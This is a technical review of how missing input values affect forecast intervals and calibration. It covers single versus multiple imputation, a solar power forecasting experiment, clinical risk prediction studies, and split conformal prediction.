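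Carrying the last value forward filled in missing values most accurately, reducing the average squared error by 0.41 of a variable's variance compared with filling in the mean. Random forest imputation, averaged over 30 draws, reduced it by 0.33. Carrying the last value forward also gave the most accurate blood pressure forecasts, although the methods differed very little. Digitale and colleagues concluded that multiple imputation "may not be optimal for prediction models". They also object that the software they used refits its imputation model for every new patient, which is too slow for real-time forecasts.

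The set-up somewhat favoured carrying values forward, because an interpolated value tends to lie close to the last measured one. To check this, the researchers separately scored the values that hospital staff had recorded. Carrying values forward still did best on those, but by a smaller margin. Its advantage also depends on how slowly a variable changes, as its error fell almost steadily when the correlation between consecutive readings rose.

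These results are good evidence about point forecasts, but the study did not measure intervals. The researchers used their 30 imputations in two ways: they averaged the filled-in values before training one model, or trained 30 models and averaged their forecasts. Both methods produce a single point forecast, and the comparison did not use the spread of the 30 forecasts, from which a forecaster would estimate V. Carrying the last value forward might have given sound intervals too, if σ² had been estimated from errors on rows filled in the same way.

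Forecast accuracy alone can't reveal overconfidence because two methods can make identical forecasts with different intervals. In the linear example with X₁ missing, filling in the best guess and averaging over many random draws both give a forecast of 2.6 × X₂, with an average squared error of 2.44. When σ² comes from complete rows, the intervals cover 79% of outcomes with the single fill and 95% with the random draws. The squared error reveals the problem only when compared with the variance used for the interval, which is 1 for the single fill.

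The accuracy of the fills is also an unreliable guide to the accuracy of the forecasts. Ramosaj and colleagues also deleted values from five real datasets, one of which contained 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. When the share of missing values in that dataset rose from 10% to 50%, the error of the fills rose by 8.4%, but the squared error of a random forest's forecasts rose by 127.6%. They interpret this as a sign that a slight loss of imputation accuracy can seriously harm forecasts. A simpler explanation is that five times as many values were missing, while the error of the fills is an average per missing value. V grows with the number of gaps even if each fill is as good as before.

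On the real datasets, the best-guess methods generally gave more accurate imputed values and forecasts than MICE, but in the simulated data, MICE with normal errors had nearly the same coverage as missForest. Ramosaj and colleagues concluded that a low imputation error does not directly indicate good coverage.

Statisticians who estimate relationships from incomplete data met this problem earlier. *How to evaluate imputation methods*, a section of van Buuren's book, recommends first checking that estimates are unbiased and that intervals reach their nominal coverage, and only then preferring the method with shorter intervals. In the simulation in *Imputation is not prediction*, the method with the more accurate imputed values gave confidence intervals that were too short. *Missing value imputation with adversarial random forests* (2025) scores single imputation by its error and multiple imputation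 by the coverage of confidence intervals for regression coefficients. Because that coverage concerns averages over many rows, it doesn't show how well the imputed draws would work for a forecast from one incomplete row.

Forecasters can apply van Buuren's order by checking the coverage of forecast intervals before comparing their width. In the solar experiment by Pashmchi and colleagues, multiple imputation raised a neural network's coverage from 83.0% to 93.1% with no material change in accuracy.

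## The solar power experiment

The neural network's rise from 83.0% to 93.1% comes from an experiment in which Pashmchi and colleagues directly compared single and multiple imputation at prediction time. They used almost a year of output from solar panels in Serbia, after deleting whole weeks of readings. Pashmchi's doctoral thesis, *Stochastic kNN-based Imputation for Recovering Missing Value Distributions* (2026), describes the experiment at greater length.

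She wrote the thesis at SAP Labs France, which develops software for managing electric-car charging. The company has solar panels at its site in Mougins, and more than 30% of their output readings are missing. Legal restrictions prevented her and her colleagues from using SAP's data in the study, so they deleted a similar share of a public record.

### How solar forecasters handle gaps

Pashmchi and colleagues found little overlap between two lines of solar research. Work on forecast intervals, which uses methods such as Gaussian processes, ensembles and quantile regression, assumes complete records. The nine gap-filling studies treated the filled-in values as if they had been observed.

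At least two of the nine studies used methods that could have represented the uncertainty in the missing values. SolarGAN, a pair of neural networks trained against each other, turns random noise into plausible readings. Running it repeatedly would have given several different completed records, but its developers used only one. Another group estimated a panel's missing output from neighbouring panels with a Gaussian process, which supplies a variance with each estimate, but passed only the estimates to the forecasting model. Three of the studies, two of them by the same group, filled gaps in the test input, the case that matters most for a single forecast.

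Wind forecasters had already gone further. In *Wind energy forecasting with missing values within a fully conditional specification framework*, Wen, Pinson and colleagues (2022) treated the future output as one more missing value. They drew it and the missing inputs together many times, and the draws of future output formed the forecast distribution. On American wind data with scattered and block gaps, this beat filling the gaps first and forecasting afterwards, especially for probabilistic forecasts. The solar paper doesn't cite this work, and its claim to be new holds for solar power but not for renewable energy as a whole.

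Single imputation is still used for wind as well. The method in *Nonparametric End-to-End Probabilistic Forecasting of Distributed Generation Outputs Considering Missing Data Imputation* (2024) fills each gap with the median of the model's own forecast and trains the model to predict quantiles from the completed data.

### The record and the deleted weeks

The data come from Vodena's *Solar energy production dataset*, which covers industrial facilities in the city of Čačak from November 2022 to November 2023. Vodena combined 15-minute recordings from three locations into hourly values to make the sites harder to identify. The files also contain air temperature, cloud cover and several measures of sunlight, but Pashmchi and colleagues used only solar output and total sunlight on a level surface for the 48 inputs.

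The record has about 8,275 hours, or 345 days including nights. The researchers kept it in time order, trained the models on the hours up to 25 August 2023 and tested them on the remaining 1,650. The test period therefore runs from late August to about the beginning of November, while the training data contain no September or October. The sun is as high in spring, so the training data include similar conditions, but the change of season may still explain some of the test errors.

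They then deleted several whole weeks of output from both parts, 29.5% of all output readings, and left the irradiance complete. They intended the gaps to resemble failures of a sensor or an inverter (the device that converts the panels' current for the grid). The gaps are more like sensor failures, because the panels were working normally in the deleted weeks and only the record was gone. When an inverter fails, the plant stops delivering power. A real record that the researchers plot, from their institute EURECOM, also has long stretches of zero output, which a program would treat as genuine readings and not impute.

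### Three setups and four models

The three setups differ in where the researchers used several imputations.

- **Single/single.** They filled each gap once, in the training data and in the test inputs, with the average output of the recorded hours that had the most similar irradiance.
- **Single/multiple.** They trained on the same singly filled data but drew B values for each gap in the test inputs.
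- **Multiple/multiple.** They also completed the training data B times, trained a model on each version and gave each model its own completed test input.

The random draws come from kNNSampler, and Rubin's rule combines the B forecasts. Pashmchi adds that the output to be forecast was never used to impute a test input. In every setup, the noise variance σ² is the average squared training residual.

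The four forecasting models were a random forest, a nearest-neighbour average, a neural network with two hidden layers, and Lasso, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients and sets some to zero. The researchers tuned each model by training it on earlier hours and checking it on later ones.

The first table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals based on a normal distribution.

| Setup (training/test) | B | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Lasso |
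|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | – | 74.4% | 83.8% | 83.0% | 85.1% |
| Single/multiple | 5 | 84.1% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Single/multiple | 10 | 83.9% | 88.1% | 90.5% | 91.5% |
| Multiple/multiple | 5 | 85.2% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Multiple/multiple | 10 | 84.5% | 92.1% | 93.6% | 92.8% |

The second gives the same figures for intervals based on a gamma distribution.

| Setup (training/test) | B | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Lasso |
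|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | – | 70.7% | 78.8% | 72.1% | 70.1% |
| Single/multiple | 5 | 80.7% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 77.0% |
| Single/multiple | 10 | 80.9% | 83.6% | 79.5% | 76.5% |
| Multiple/multiple | 5 | 83.7% | 88.1% | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Multiple/multiple | 10 | 82.9% | 88.7% | 84.7% | 79.2% |

Multiple imputation gave higher coverage than the single/single setup for all four models, both distributions and both values of B. This consistency is the strongest evidence in the study because the setups share the same test hours.

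No result reaches 95%, however, and the highest is 93.6%, for the neural network with ten imputations. Pashmchi and colleagues conclude that accounting for the missing data "restores calibration". In her thesis, Pashmchi writes more cautiously that it "improves calibration" and that "some undercoverage remains". Chance alone could explain a shortfall of a point or two, but it could not plausibly explain the forest's 85%. The standard error would be about 0.7 points if the 1,100 test hours were independent, and it is probably larger because consecutive hours are not.

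Dark hours probably inflate all the normal-based coverage figures. About half the hours between late August and early November are dark. If the intervals covered every one of them, 93.6% coverage overall would mean about 87% in daylight, and the forest's 74.4% with single imputation would mean about 49%. The paper doesn't report coverage separately for day and night.

### Accuracy and the number of imputations

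The researchers measured accuracy by the root mean squared error of the forecasts, divided by the largest output in the test data. This normalized error stayed between 0.121 and 0.136 in all runs, and for any one model it differed by at most 0.005 between setups.

| Setup (training/test) | B | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | – | 0.123 | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.132 |
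| Single/multiple | 5 | 0.127 | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| Single/multiple | 10 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Multiple/multiple | 5 | 0.127 | 0.136 | 0.125 | 0.132 |
| Multiple/multiple | 10 | 0.126 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.130 |

Forecasts with five draws were slightly worse than with one fill, except for Lasso, where they were equal. Forecasts with ten draws were better than with five for every model. Averaging a few random draws would produce this pattern, since it adds V/B to the error variance, but the differences are small enough that chance variation in the draws could also matter. An error of 12% of peak output is large for a forecast one hour ahead when half the hours are dark, and the paper doesn't compare it with a simple benchmark, such as repeating the last reading.

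Going from five imputations to ten changed coverage by at most 0.8 percentage points in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was the neural network with gamma intervals and multiple imputation in both places, where coverage rose from 78.3% to 84.7%. The conclusion that five imputations are enough therefore rests mainly on the normal intervals.

### Which hours can change

Single/single and single/multiple differ only in how they treat the test inputs. If both use the same fitted model, an hour with complete inputs gets the same forecast and interval in both, because there is nothing to impute. Any gain in coverage must therefore come from hours with incomplete inputs. The forest's coverage rose by 9.7 points, so at least 9.7% of the scored hours must have had incomplete inputs.

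The paper doesn't give that share, but its scoring rule limits it. Because the rule leaves out hours with deleted outputs, each gap contributes only 24 scored hours with incomplete inputs, however long the gap lasts. (The formula for the rule takes its missingness marker from the latest input hour, not from the hour being forecast. Read literally, it gives 23.)

The table gives the share for different numbers of separate one-week gaps. The first 24 test hours serve only as inputs, which leaves 1,626 forecasts. The last column assumes that half of the affected hours are dark and already covered.

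| Gaps in the test period | Test period deleted | Scored hours with incomplete inputs | Largest possible rise in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 24 of 1,458 (1.6%) | 0.8 points |
| 2 | 20% | 48 of 1,290 (3.7%) | 1.9 points |
| 3 | 31% | 72 of 1,122 (6.4%) | 3.2 points |
| 4 | 41% | 96 of 954 (10.1%) | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 51% | 120 of 786 (15.3%) | 7.6 points |
| 6 | 61% | 144 of 618 (23.3%) | 11.7 points |

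If the researchers deleted about the same share of the test period as of the whole record, there were at most three such gaps. Coverage could have risen by at most 6.4 points if every affected hour moved inside its interval, and by about 3 points if the dark hours were already inside. With five imputations, coverage actually rose by 9.7 points for the forest, 7.0 for the neural network, 5.6 for Lasso and 4.7 for nearest neighbours. Gaps of several weeks would make the mismatch worse, because fewer of them would fit into the same deleted share.

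The published description must therefore be incomplete. The test period may have lost far more than 29.5% of its readings, in at least four gaps and probably six. The researchers plot the record after the deletion, but neither the caption nor the text gives the number or length of the gaps in the test period.

Training the forest and the neural network involves random choices, so part of their rise could come from a different fitted model. That can't explain the rise for Lasso or nearest neighbours, which always give the same model for the same training data and settings.

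The most likely explanation is that the researchers also scored hours inside the gaps. They write that they deleted readings, instead of using a record with natural gaps, so that they could check coverage against the true values, which makes little sense if they never scored the deleted hours. If they did, 573 of the 1,626 forecasts (35%) would have incomplete inputs when there are three gaps, and coverage would rise by 9.7 points if the intervals for only about a quarter of those forecasts went from missing the true value to containing it. The results would also be more useful, because they would describe forecasts made during an outage and not just on the day after it. Reporting coverage separately for hours with complete and incomplete inputs would settle the question.

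### What filled-in targets do to the error spread

The gaps in the training data affect the interval for every hour, including hours with complete inputs. Each training row pairs a 24-hour window with the next hour's output as the target. When that output falls in a deleted week, the researchers fill in the target too and still include the row in the average squared residual that they use as σ².

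Single imputation fills a missing target with the average output at that hour's irradiance. Filled targets are easier to predict because they lack the scatter of real readings around this average, and their small residuals lower the estimate of σ².

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose each hour's output equals the typical output for its irradiance plus a deviation with variance 600, and half of any deviation carries over to the next hour. A model given the latest reading can predict a quarter of that variance, which leaves 450. Uncertainty about the next hour's irradiance adds another 450, so σ² is 900. For rows inside a deleted week, neither the filled inputs nor the filled target contains a deviation, so the residual variance is only 450. If 30% of the training rows fall inside deleted weeks, the average residual variance is 0.7 × 900 + 0.3 × 450 = 765. Intervals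 built from this average cover 92.9% of outcomes when the inputs are complete.

Random draws restore the scatter, but here they overshoot. The researchers draw each hour separately, so the deviation in a drawn input is unrelated to the deviation in the drawn target. A linear model fitted to all the rows carries over 0.35 of a deviation instead of 0.5, and the average residual variance is about 980. Coverage for complete inputs becomes 95.7%. In this example, imputing the training data several times widens every interval by about 13%, which slightly overcorrects a real error. The excess width can offset other causes of low coverage, such as a change of season, without anyone noticing.

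Multiple imputation of the training data also adds to the spread of the forecasts because the B trained models differ. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the change in σ².

The forest gained only 1.1 points from this step with normal intervals. Its residuals are too small partly because most of its trees were trained on the target they are predicting. Such a tree follows a randomly drawn target almost as closely as a smooth one, so adding scatter to the targets raises the forest's residuals less than Lasso's. With single imputation, the forest was one of the two most accurate models, at 0.123 against 0.132 for Lasso, yet its coverage was more than ten points lower. An accurate model with low coverage must have narrow intervals, or a few unusually large errors among many small ones.

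### Gaps in the inputs against gaps in the training data

Pashmchi and colleagues conclude that most of the extra uncertainty comes from missing test inputs, because coverage rose more when they drew several values for each missing test input than when they did so for the training data. The table gives the gains in percentage points for B = 5.

| Model | Normal: test inputs | Normal: training data | Gamma: test inputs | Gamma: training data |
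|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 9.7 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Neural network | 7.0 | 3.1 | 6.6 | −0.4 |
| Lasso | 5.6 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 2.5 |

Seven of the eight comparisons support them. The exception is nearest neighbours with gamma intervals, where the training data mattered more. This was also true with ten imputations (5.1 points against 4.8).

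The comparison favours the test inputs because the experiment always switched them to multiple imputation before the training data. The same widening adds less coverage when coverage is already near 90% than when the interval is narrow. If the errors were normal, the nearest-neighbour intervals would extend 1.40 standard deviations of the actual error on each side of the forecast with single imputation, 1.58 with multiple imputation of the test inputs, and 1.76 with multiple imputation of the training data as well. Both steps widen the intervals by the same amount, but the first raises coverage by 4.7 points and the second by 3.6. A fourth setup, with several imputations in training and one at test time, would have shown how much the training data contribute on their own.

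In theory, the same ranking should still hold for an individual forecast made during an outage. The researchers had thousands of training rows, which limits the damage from gaps in the training data, but nothing averages out the error in an imputed last reading.

### Why the gamma intervals did worse

With multiple/multiple imputation and B = 5, coverage was lower with gamma intervals than with normal intervals, by about 14 percentage points for the neural network and Lasso, 4 for nearest neighbours and 1.5 for the forest. Pashmchi and colleagues report the low coverage without explaining it.

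Night hours could explain both the loss and its pattern. The lower end of a gamma interval is always above zero, so an output of exactly zero falls outside it. The one exception is that the researchers set the interval to exactly zero when the forecast is zero or negative. A forest or a nearest-neighbour average forecasts exactly zero at night if all the similar hours it draws on had zero output, but lasso and the neural network usually forecast a small positive or negative number. If the forecast at night is 5 kilowatt-hours with a standard deviation of 30, the gamma interval runs from just above 0 to about 54, and the true output of 0 counts as a miss.

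This may also be why the neural network's gamma coverage jumped by 6.4 points between five and ten imputations. If the average night forecast shifted from slightly above zero to slightly below it, many dark hours would have changed from misses to hits at once. Starting the interval at zero, or leaving dark hours out of the forecast and the score, would fix this. Until someone tries one of these, the experiment is weak evidence against the gamma distribution in daylight.

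### The run that is missing

The researchers had the original readings and describe the forecasting method for complete data, but they report no coverage for that case, so the share of the shortfall due to missing readings is unknown. With 48 inputs and thousands of rows, Lasso's training residuals are barely too small, so its 85.1% coverage must have other causes. Missing inputs and filled-in targets are two of them. The change of season may be another, as may noise that varies through the day, since a single σ² for all hours is too small at noon.

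In *Tackling Missing Values in Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting*, Wen, Pinson and colleagues (2024) deleted scattered readings from seven years of complete hourly data and also trained a reference model on the complete record. They scored the whole forecast distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. The scores below are for forecasts one to three hours ahead with 20% of readings missing.

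| Method | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, trained on complete data | 6.9 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Multiple imputation of inputs and outcome together | 6.9 | 9.1 | 10.9 |
| Single imputation, then a normal distribution | 7.6 | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| Single imputation, then quantile regression | 7.8 | 10.1 | 11.9 |

Multiple imputation with missing readings matched or beat the reference, a quantile regression with complete data. Missing readings can't add information, so the reference must have been the weaker type of model. A clean comparison would use the same model with and without gaps.

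The normal distribution fitted after single imputation had coverage close to the reference's, but its overall score was worse. Wen and colleagues trained it on imputed rows, so its spread could include the error from missing inputs, as in the random forest simulations by Ramosaj and colleagues. Coverage after single imputation was much worse in the solar study. One difference is that the solar study also imputed the targets. Another is that the gaps in the wind data were scattered, which left neighbouring readings to impute from.

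The solar paper also reports no interval widths. It plots intervals for three arbitrarily chosen days, and these are visibly wider with multiple imputation, but the plots aren't enough to calculate an average width or an interval score. Coverage of 93% is better if the intervals widen where they need to than if they all widen by the same amount, and the reported figures don't show which happened.

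All the results come from one site and one choice of deleted weeks. Pashmchi and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests at other sites, in other climates and with other missingness mechanisms. Repeating the deletion with different weeks would need only more computing time, and would show how much the results depend on the weather just after the gaps.

### Intervals as a fault alarm

Pashmchi also used the forest's intervals to flag possible faults. An hour whose output fell outside its 99% interval counted as a potential anomaly.

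| Distribution | Single/single | Single/multiple | Multiple/multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Gamma | 19 | 8 | 3 |

She interprets the drop in flags as fewer false alarms. The counts appear to cover only the three days (72 hours) she plots, because the forest's low coverage would produce far more flags over the whole test period. Well-calibrated 99% intervals would flag less than one hour in 72 on average, so even three or four flags are too many unless some were real faults. Nobody had marked which hours contained faults, so the counts can't show whether the wider intervals would also miss real ones. An operator would need to know how often the alarm is false and how often it misses a fault before relying on it.

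## Patient records with real gaps

Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, used hospital records with naturally occurring gaps, covering ten physiological measurements for each of 9,103 seriously ill patients. Of the 1,024 possible missingness patterns, only 23 occurred. Albumin, a blood protein, was missing for 3,370 patients, while creatinine, another blood test, was missing for 66. Deleting values independently at random would not produce such uneven gaps.

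When the gaps in patient records are real, nobody knows the missing values, so researchers can't check whether an imputed albumin level was close to the true one or run the same model on complete data for comparison. They can still score the forecasts, because hospitals usually know whether a patient died even when a blood test is missing.

### Forecasts that are probabilities

Many medical forecasts are probabilities, such as a 30% risk of death within two years. These forecasts have no interval, because the outcome is either death or survival and a 95% range could contain only one of these or both. The probability itself must reflect all the uncertainty, including uncertainty from missing inputs.

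Suppose a lost heart measurement has two equally likely values, one implying a 10% risk and the other 50%. The right forecast is the average, 30%. An outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the average variance within the two cases is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. The variance between them is 0.2² = 0.04. These add up to 0.21, which is the variance of a 30% forecast, 0.3 × 0.7, so averaging the probabilities accounts for the missing input without the extra variance term in Rubin's rule.

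If the forecaster fills the gap with one random draw, the forecast is either 10% or 50%, but 30% of such patients die whichever value is drawn. This error corresponds to an overconfident interval. Correct coverage corresponds to *calibration*, which means that about 30% of the patients given a risk of about 30% die.

### Two groups of patients

Mertens, Banzato and de Wreede (2020), in *Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome*, studied forecasts of early death in two sets of records. One covered heart patients who had received an implant that coordinates the heartbeat, and the other covered leukaemia patients who had received a stem cell transplant.

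| | Heart implant | Leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,053 | 694 |
| Records with missing inputs | 50% | 35% |
| Main gaps | One measurement of the heart's left ventricle | Genetic abnormalities (25%), general fitness (9%), remission status (6%) |
| Outcome | Death within two years (153 patients) | Death within one year (184 patients) |

The heart measurement was missing because a device had failed, so Mertens and colleagues consider "missing completely at random" a reasonable assumption. They don't make that assumption for the leukaemia data, which came from 32 transplant centres. In both groups they counted patients who left follow-up early as survivors.

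As with the solar forecasts, the imputation should use the training patients' outcomes but not the test patients' outcomes. Mertens and colleagues do this as follows.

1. Divide the patients at random into ten groups and delete the outcomes of one group.
2. Keep that group's inputs in the table and run the imputation program MICE on the whole table, treating the deleted outcomes as missing.
3. Discard the imputed outcomes and fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, to the other nine groups.
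4. Forecast the outcomes of the left-out group from its completed inputs, and repeat for each group.

A hospital could treat a new patient the same way, by adding a row with a blank outcome. But it would have to keep the original data and rerun the imputation for each patient, which Mercaldo and Blume consider impractical in most clinics.

### Averaging predictions or pooling coefficients

With B imputations, the developer has B completed datasets and a model fitted to each. *Prediction averaging* applies each model to its own completed copy of the patient's record and averages the B probabilities. *Coefficient pooling* averages the coefficients of the B models into a single model, then applies that model to each completed copy. For a patient with a complete record, coefficient pooling gives one probability, while prediction averaging still combines B probabilities.

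Averaging the predicted risks and pooling the coefficients give different results because risk is a curved function of the log-odds in logistic regression. Suppose two fitted models give a patient with complete records risks of 10% and 50%. Averaging the risks gives 30%. Pooling the coefficients averages the two log-odds instead, which gives a risk of 25%. Real models fitted to different imputations usually differ much less than this.

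Mertens and colleagues found practically the same accuracy with both methods, as measured by the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower scores are better. Averaging the imputed inputs before applying the pooled model made no material difference.

### How far one patient's probability moves

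The two methods differed in how much a patient's probability changed when the researchers repeated the whole analysis with new imputations. Mertens and colleagues ran each analysis ten times and calculated how far each forecast lay from that patient's average. R is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of these deviations, in percentage points. It uses only patients with an average risk between 20% and 80%, since probabilities near 0 or 1 can vary less. The table gives R for the heart patients.

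| Method | Records | B = 1 | B = 10 | B = 100 | B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction averaging | Incomplete | 20.6 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Prediction averaging | Complete | 9.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Coefficient pooling | Incomplete | 20.6 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Coefficient pooling | Complete | 9.9 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

With one imputation, a patient with an incomplete record and an average risk of 30% would get a forecast outside roughly 20% to 40% in about one run in five. For leukaemia patients, R with one imputation was 15.3 for incomplete records and 9.6 for complete ones. Forecasts for complete records vary too, because imputing other patients' data changes the fitted model.

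Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers should stop using single imputation for prediction and may need close to 1,000 imputations, whereas most clinical studies use five to ten. For patients with incomplete records, R fell below one point only with prediction averaging and 1,000 imputations.

This instability barely affects the Brier score. If the deviations are roughly normal, an R of 20.6 means a standard deviation of about 0.08, which adds only 0.08², or about 0.006, to the expected squared error. For comparison, forecasting the overall death rate for every heart patient would give a Brier score of about 0.124. The average loss can therefore be small even when one patient's forecast changes a lot, which matters if a doctor decides on treatment by comparing the risk with a threshold.

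However, R measures how repeatable a forecast is, not whether it is correct. A hospital that always filled the gap with the same average value would get the same forecast every time, but that forecast would leave out the uncertainty about the missing input. The warning applies most strongly to filling the gap with a single random draw.

The comparison also makes pooling look weaker than it is. With prediction averaging, the researchers divided the patients into ten new groups for every imputation, so averaging also smoothed out variation due to the grouping. With pooling, they kept the same groups for all B imputations. The floor of about seven points probably comes from that single grouping, since averaging 1,000 sets of coefficients should remove nearly all the variation due to imputation. A hospital that trains one model on all its patients doesn't divide them, so its pooled forecasts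 would probably be much more stable than the table suggests.

### Forecasting survival times

Mertens (2021), in *Calibration of prediction rules for life-time outcomes*, repeated the work on the same patients with the time of death as the outcome. He forecast the probability of surviving one year and five years with Cox regression, which multiplies a baseline risk over time by a factor that depends on the patient's inputs. The model includes patients who leave follow-up alive without counting them as survivors to the end.

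Averaging more predictions again reduced R. With one imputation, R for five-year survival was 15.3 points for heart patients with incomplete records and 17.3 for the corresponding leukaemia patients. With 1,000 averaged predictions, it was 0.5 in both groups. Mertens advises caution with single imputation here too. A real patient's true survival probability is unknown, so he could check bias only in simulations, where it was typically below two percentage points and never above four.

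The survival study also helps separate the effect of gaps in the test input from the effect of gaps in the training data. Mertens fixed one pooled model and applied it to 1,000 completed copies of each incomplete record. The five-year forecasts still had an R of 13.4 for heart patients and 14.0 for leukaemia patients. Comparing the squares of these figures with the squares of 15.3 and 17.3 shows that the patient's own missing inputs account for roughly three quarters of the variance in the heart group and two thirds in the leukaemia group. This agrees with Pashmchi and colleagues' conclusion that missing test inputs add more uncertainty than gaps in the training data.

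### Matching the test to future patients

When testing a model, the right way to combine imputations depends on whether future patients will have complete records. Wood, Royston and White (2015), in *The estimation and use of predictions for the assessment of model performance*, call performance on patients with complete inputs *ideal* and performance on patients with gaps *pragmatic*. They took the inputs of 708 people from a British trial of community care for psychotic illness, simulated outcomes, deleted some inputs and drew five imputations per gap. The table gives the average squared error, multiplied by 100, in their hardest linear setting, where 60% of patients lacked the strongest predictor.

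| What the test is for | Procedure | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Model fitted and tested on complete data | 59.8 |
| Complete future records | Impute with outcomes, score each dataset, average the scores | 60.7 |
| Complete future records | Impute with outcomes, average the predictions, then score | 52.1 |
| Future records with gaps | Impute without outcomes, score each dataset, average the scores | 99.9 |
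| Future records with gaps | Impute without outcomes, average the predictions, then score | 85.5 |
| Future records with gaps | Use a separate model for each set of available inputs | 75.3 |

The result of 52.1 is better than the benchmark only because the imputed inputs contain information about the outcomes. Wood and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the scores last when future records will be complete. If future records will have gaps, the developer needs to either impute the test inputs a second time without using the outcomes or build a model for each set of available inputs.

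Averaging predictions over five draws instead of using one cut the error from 99.9 to 85.5. In the earlier notation, one draw gives an error of σ² + 2V and five give σ² + 1.2V, so V is about 18 and unlimited draws would bring the error to about 82. That is still worse than the separate models. Wood and colleagues found that the difference shrank but remained with 50 imputations. In a further simulation with normally distributed data, the two approaches agreed perfectly unless the gaps depended on the outcome or one predictor was non-normal.

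Wood and colleagues found only minor differences between pooled and separate coefficients, and point out that a hospital is more likely to use a single pooled model. Mertens and colleagues object to averaging scores when the hospital will use averaged forecasts, because the averaged score describes a model built on one imputation. Both arguments are sound for their purpose, because pooling yields a model that a hospital can publish and inspect, while averaging forecasts makes them more repeatable for individual patients.

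### Coverage against the Brier score

*Prediction in the presence of missing values*, a conference abstract by Mertens (2025), compares prediction averaging with two methods that use the missingness pattern. The *missing-indicator method* adds an input that marks each gap. *Pattern submodels* are separate models, each trained only on patients with a single missingness pattern. Mertens reports that only prediction averaging guarantees the required coverage, but that the Brier score and the *AUC* strongly favour the other two. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher forecast risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

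Mertens attributes the conflict to bias in the pattern-based methods, which neither score corrects for. This is plausible for the AUC, which depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every risk would leave it unchanged. It is harder to accept for the Brier score, because on new patients a biased forecast can't score better on average than the true probability given the same information.

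The methods do not use the same information, however. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish the probability of the outcome given the observed inputs from its probability given those inputs and the missingness pattern. Prediction averaging with ordinary imputation aims to estimate the first, and pattern submodels aim to estimate the second. The two differ when gaps are informative. In the paper's example, a severe brain injury is more likely when patients with a head injury can't report whether they take anticoagulants.

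Suppose that 20 of 100 patients can't answer a question about their medication, and that 10 of those 20 have a severe injury, compared with 8 of the other 80. If medication is the only input, a forecast that ignores whether the answer is missing gives each of the 20 patients a risk of 18%, while one that uses this information gives 50%. Among these patients, the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.35 for the 18% forecast and 0.25 for the 50% forecast. The 50% forecast looks biased only when compared with the 18% forecast.

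Its advantage can disappear if the reason for the gaps changes. If the hospital starts reading medication from electronic records and the remaining gaps come from computer faults, 18% of the patients with gaps will have a severe injury. The old 50% forecast would score 0.25, against 0.15 for an 18% forecast. Catoire and colleagues call such a change *missingness shift*.

In Mercaldo and Blume's simulations, pattern submodels came very close to the lowest achievable squared error under all five missingness mechanisms. Multiple imputation did so when values were missing at random, but not when gaps were informative. On their hospital records, no method was clearly better until they added 25 points to the severity score of every patient who lacked an oxygen measurement. Pattern submodels then had much lower errors. Those records are weak evidence about natural gaps, though, because the outcome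 was a score calculated from the same measurements used as inputs.

Mertens's coverage result may or may not contradict this, because the abstract does not define coverage. If coverage means calibration among patients with each pattern, averaging fails in the head-injury example, where it forecasts 18% for a group in which half are injured. If it means how often a range around the forecast contains the probability that ignores the pattern, averaging can succeed and pattern submodels can fail. Only a simulation can test this second kind of coverage, because hospital records do not contain that probability. The 2020 and 2021 studies measured neither kind, and the abstract gives no figures or data.

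The heart records would be a useful test. If the device failures were unrelated to the patients, the two probabilities are the same, so a pattern submodel that still scored much better on them would point to a faulty imputation model.

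## Comparisons with other ways of setting the interval

Multiple imputation estimates the missing-input variance V from several draws and widens the interval to account for it. Most alternatives take the width from errors on past cases with similar gaps, or train a forecasting model that can work from an incomplete row, without estimating V. Their developers have usually compared them with single imputation and rarely with several draws at forecast time, so they are hard to rank against multiple imputation.

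### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sets the width of an interval from the ranking of past errors. It works with any forecasting model and doesn't assume that errors are normal. The *split* version has five steps, shown here for the 95% level.

1. Divide the past cases at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the imputation model and the forecasting model on the training set.
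3. Fill the gaps in each calibration case, forecast its outcome and record the size of the error.
4. Sort the n errors and take the one at rank 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 199 calibration cases, this is the 190th smallest.
5. Fill the gaps in the new case, forecast its outcome and extend the interval by that error on either side.

The method assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new case could just as well have been any of the calibration cases. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so the interval contains the outcome with probability 190/200. For other numbers of calibration cases n, coverage is at least the nominal level and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1), provided no two errors are equal.

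Zaffran and colleagues apply the same steps to quantile regression. They measure error as the distance by which an outcome falls outside the estimated interval, with a negative sign if it falls inside. They then move both ends of the interval outwards or inwards by the error at the chosen rank.

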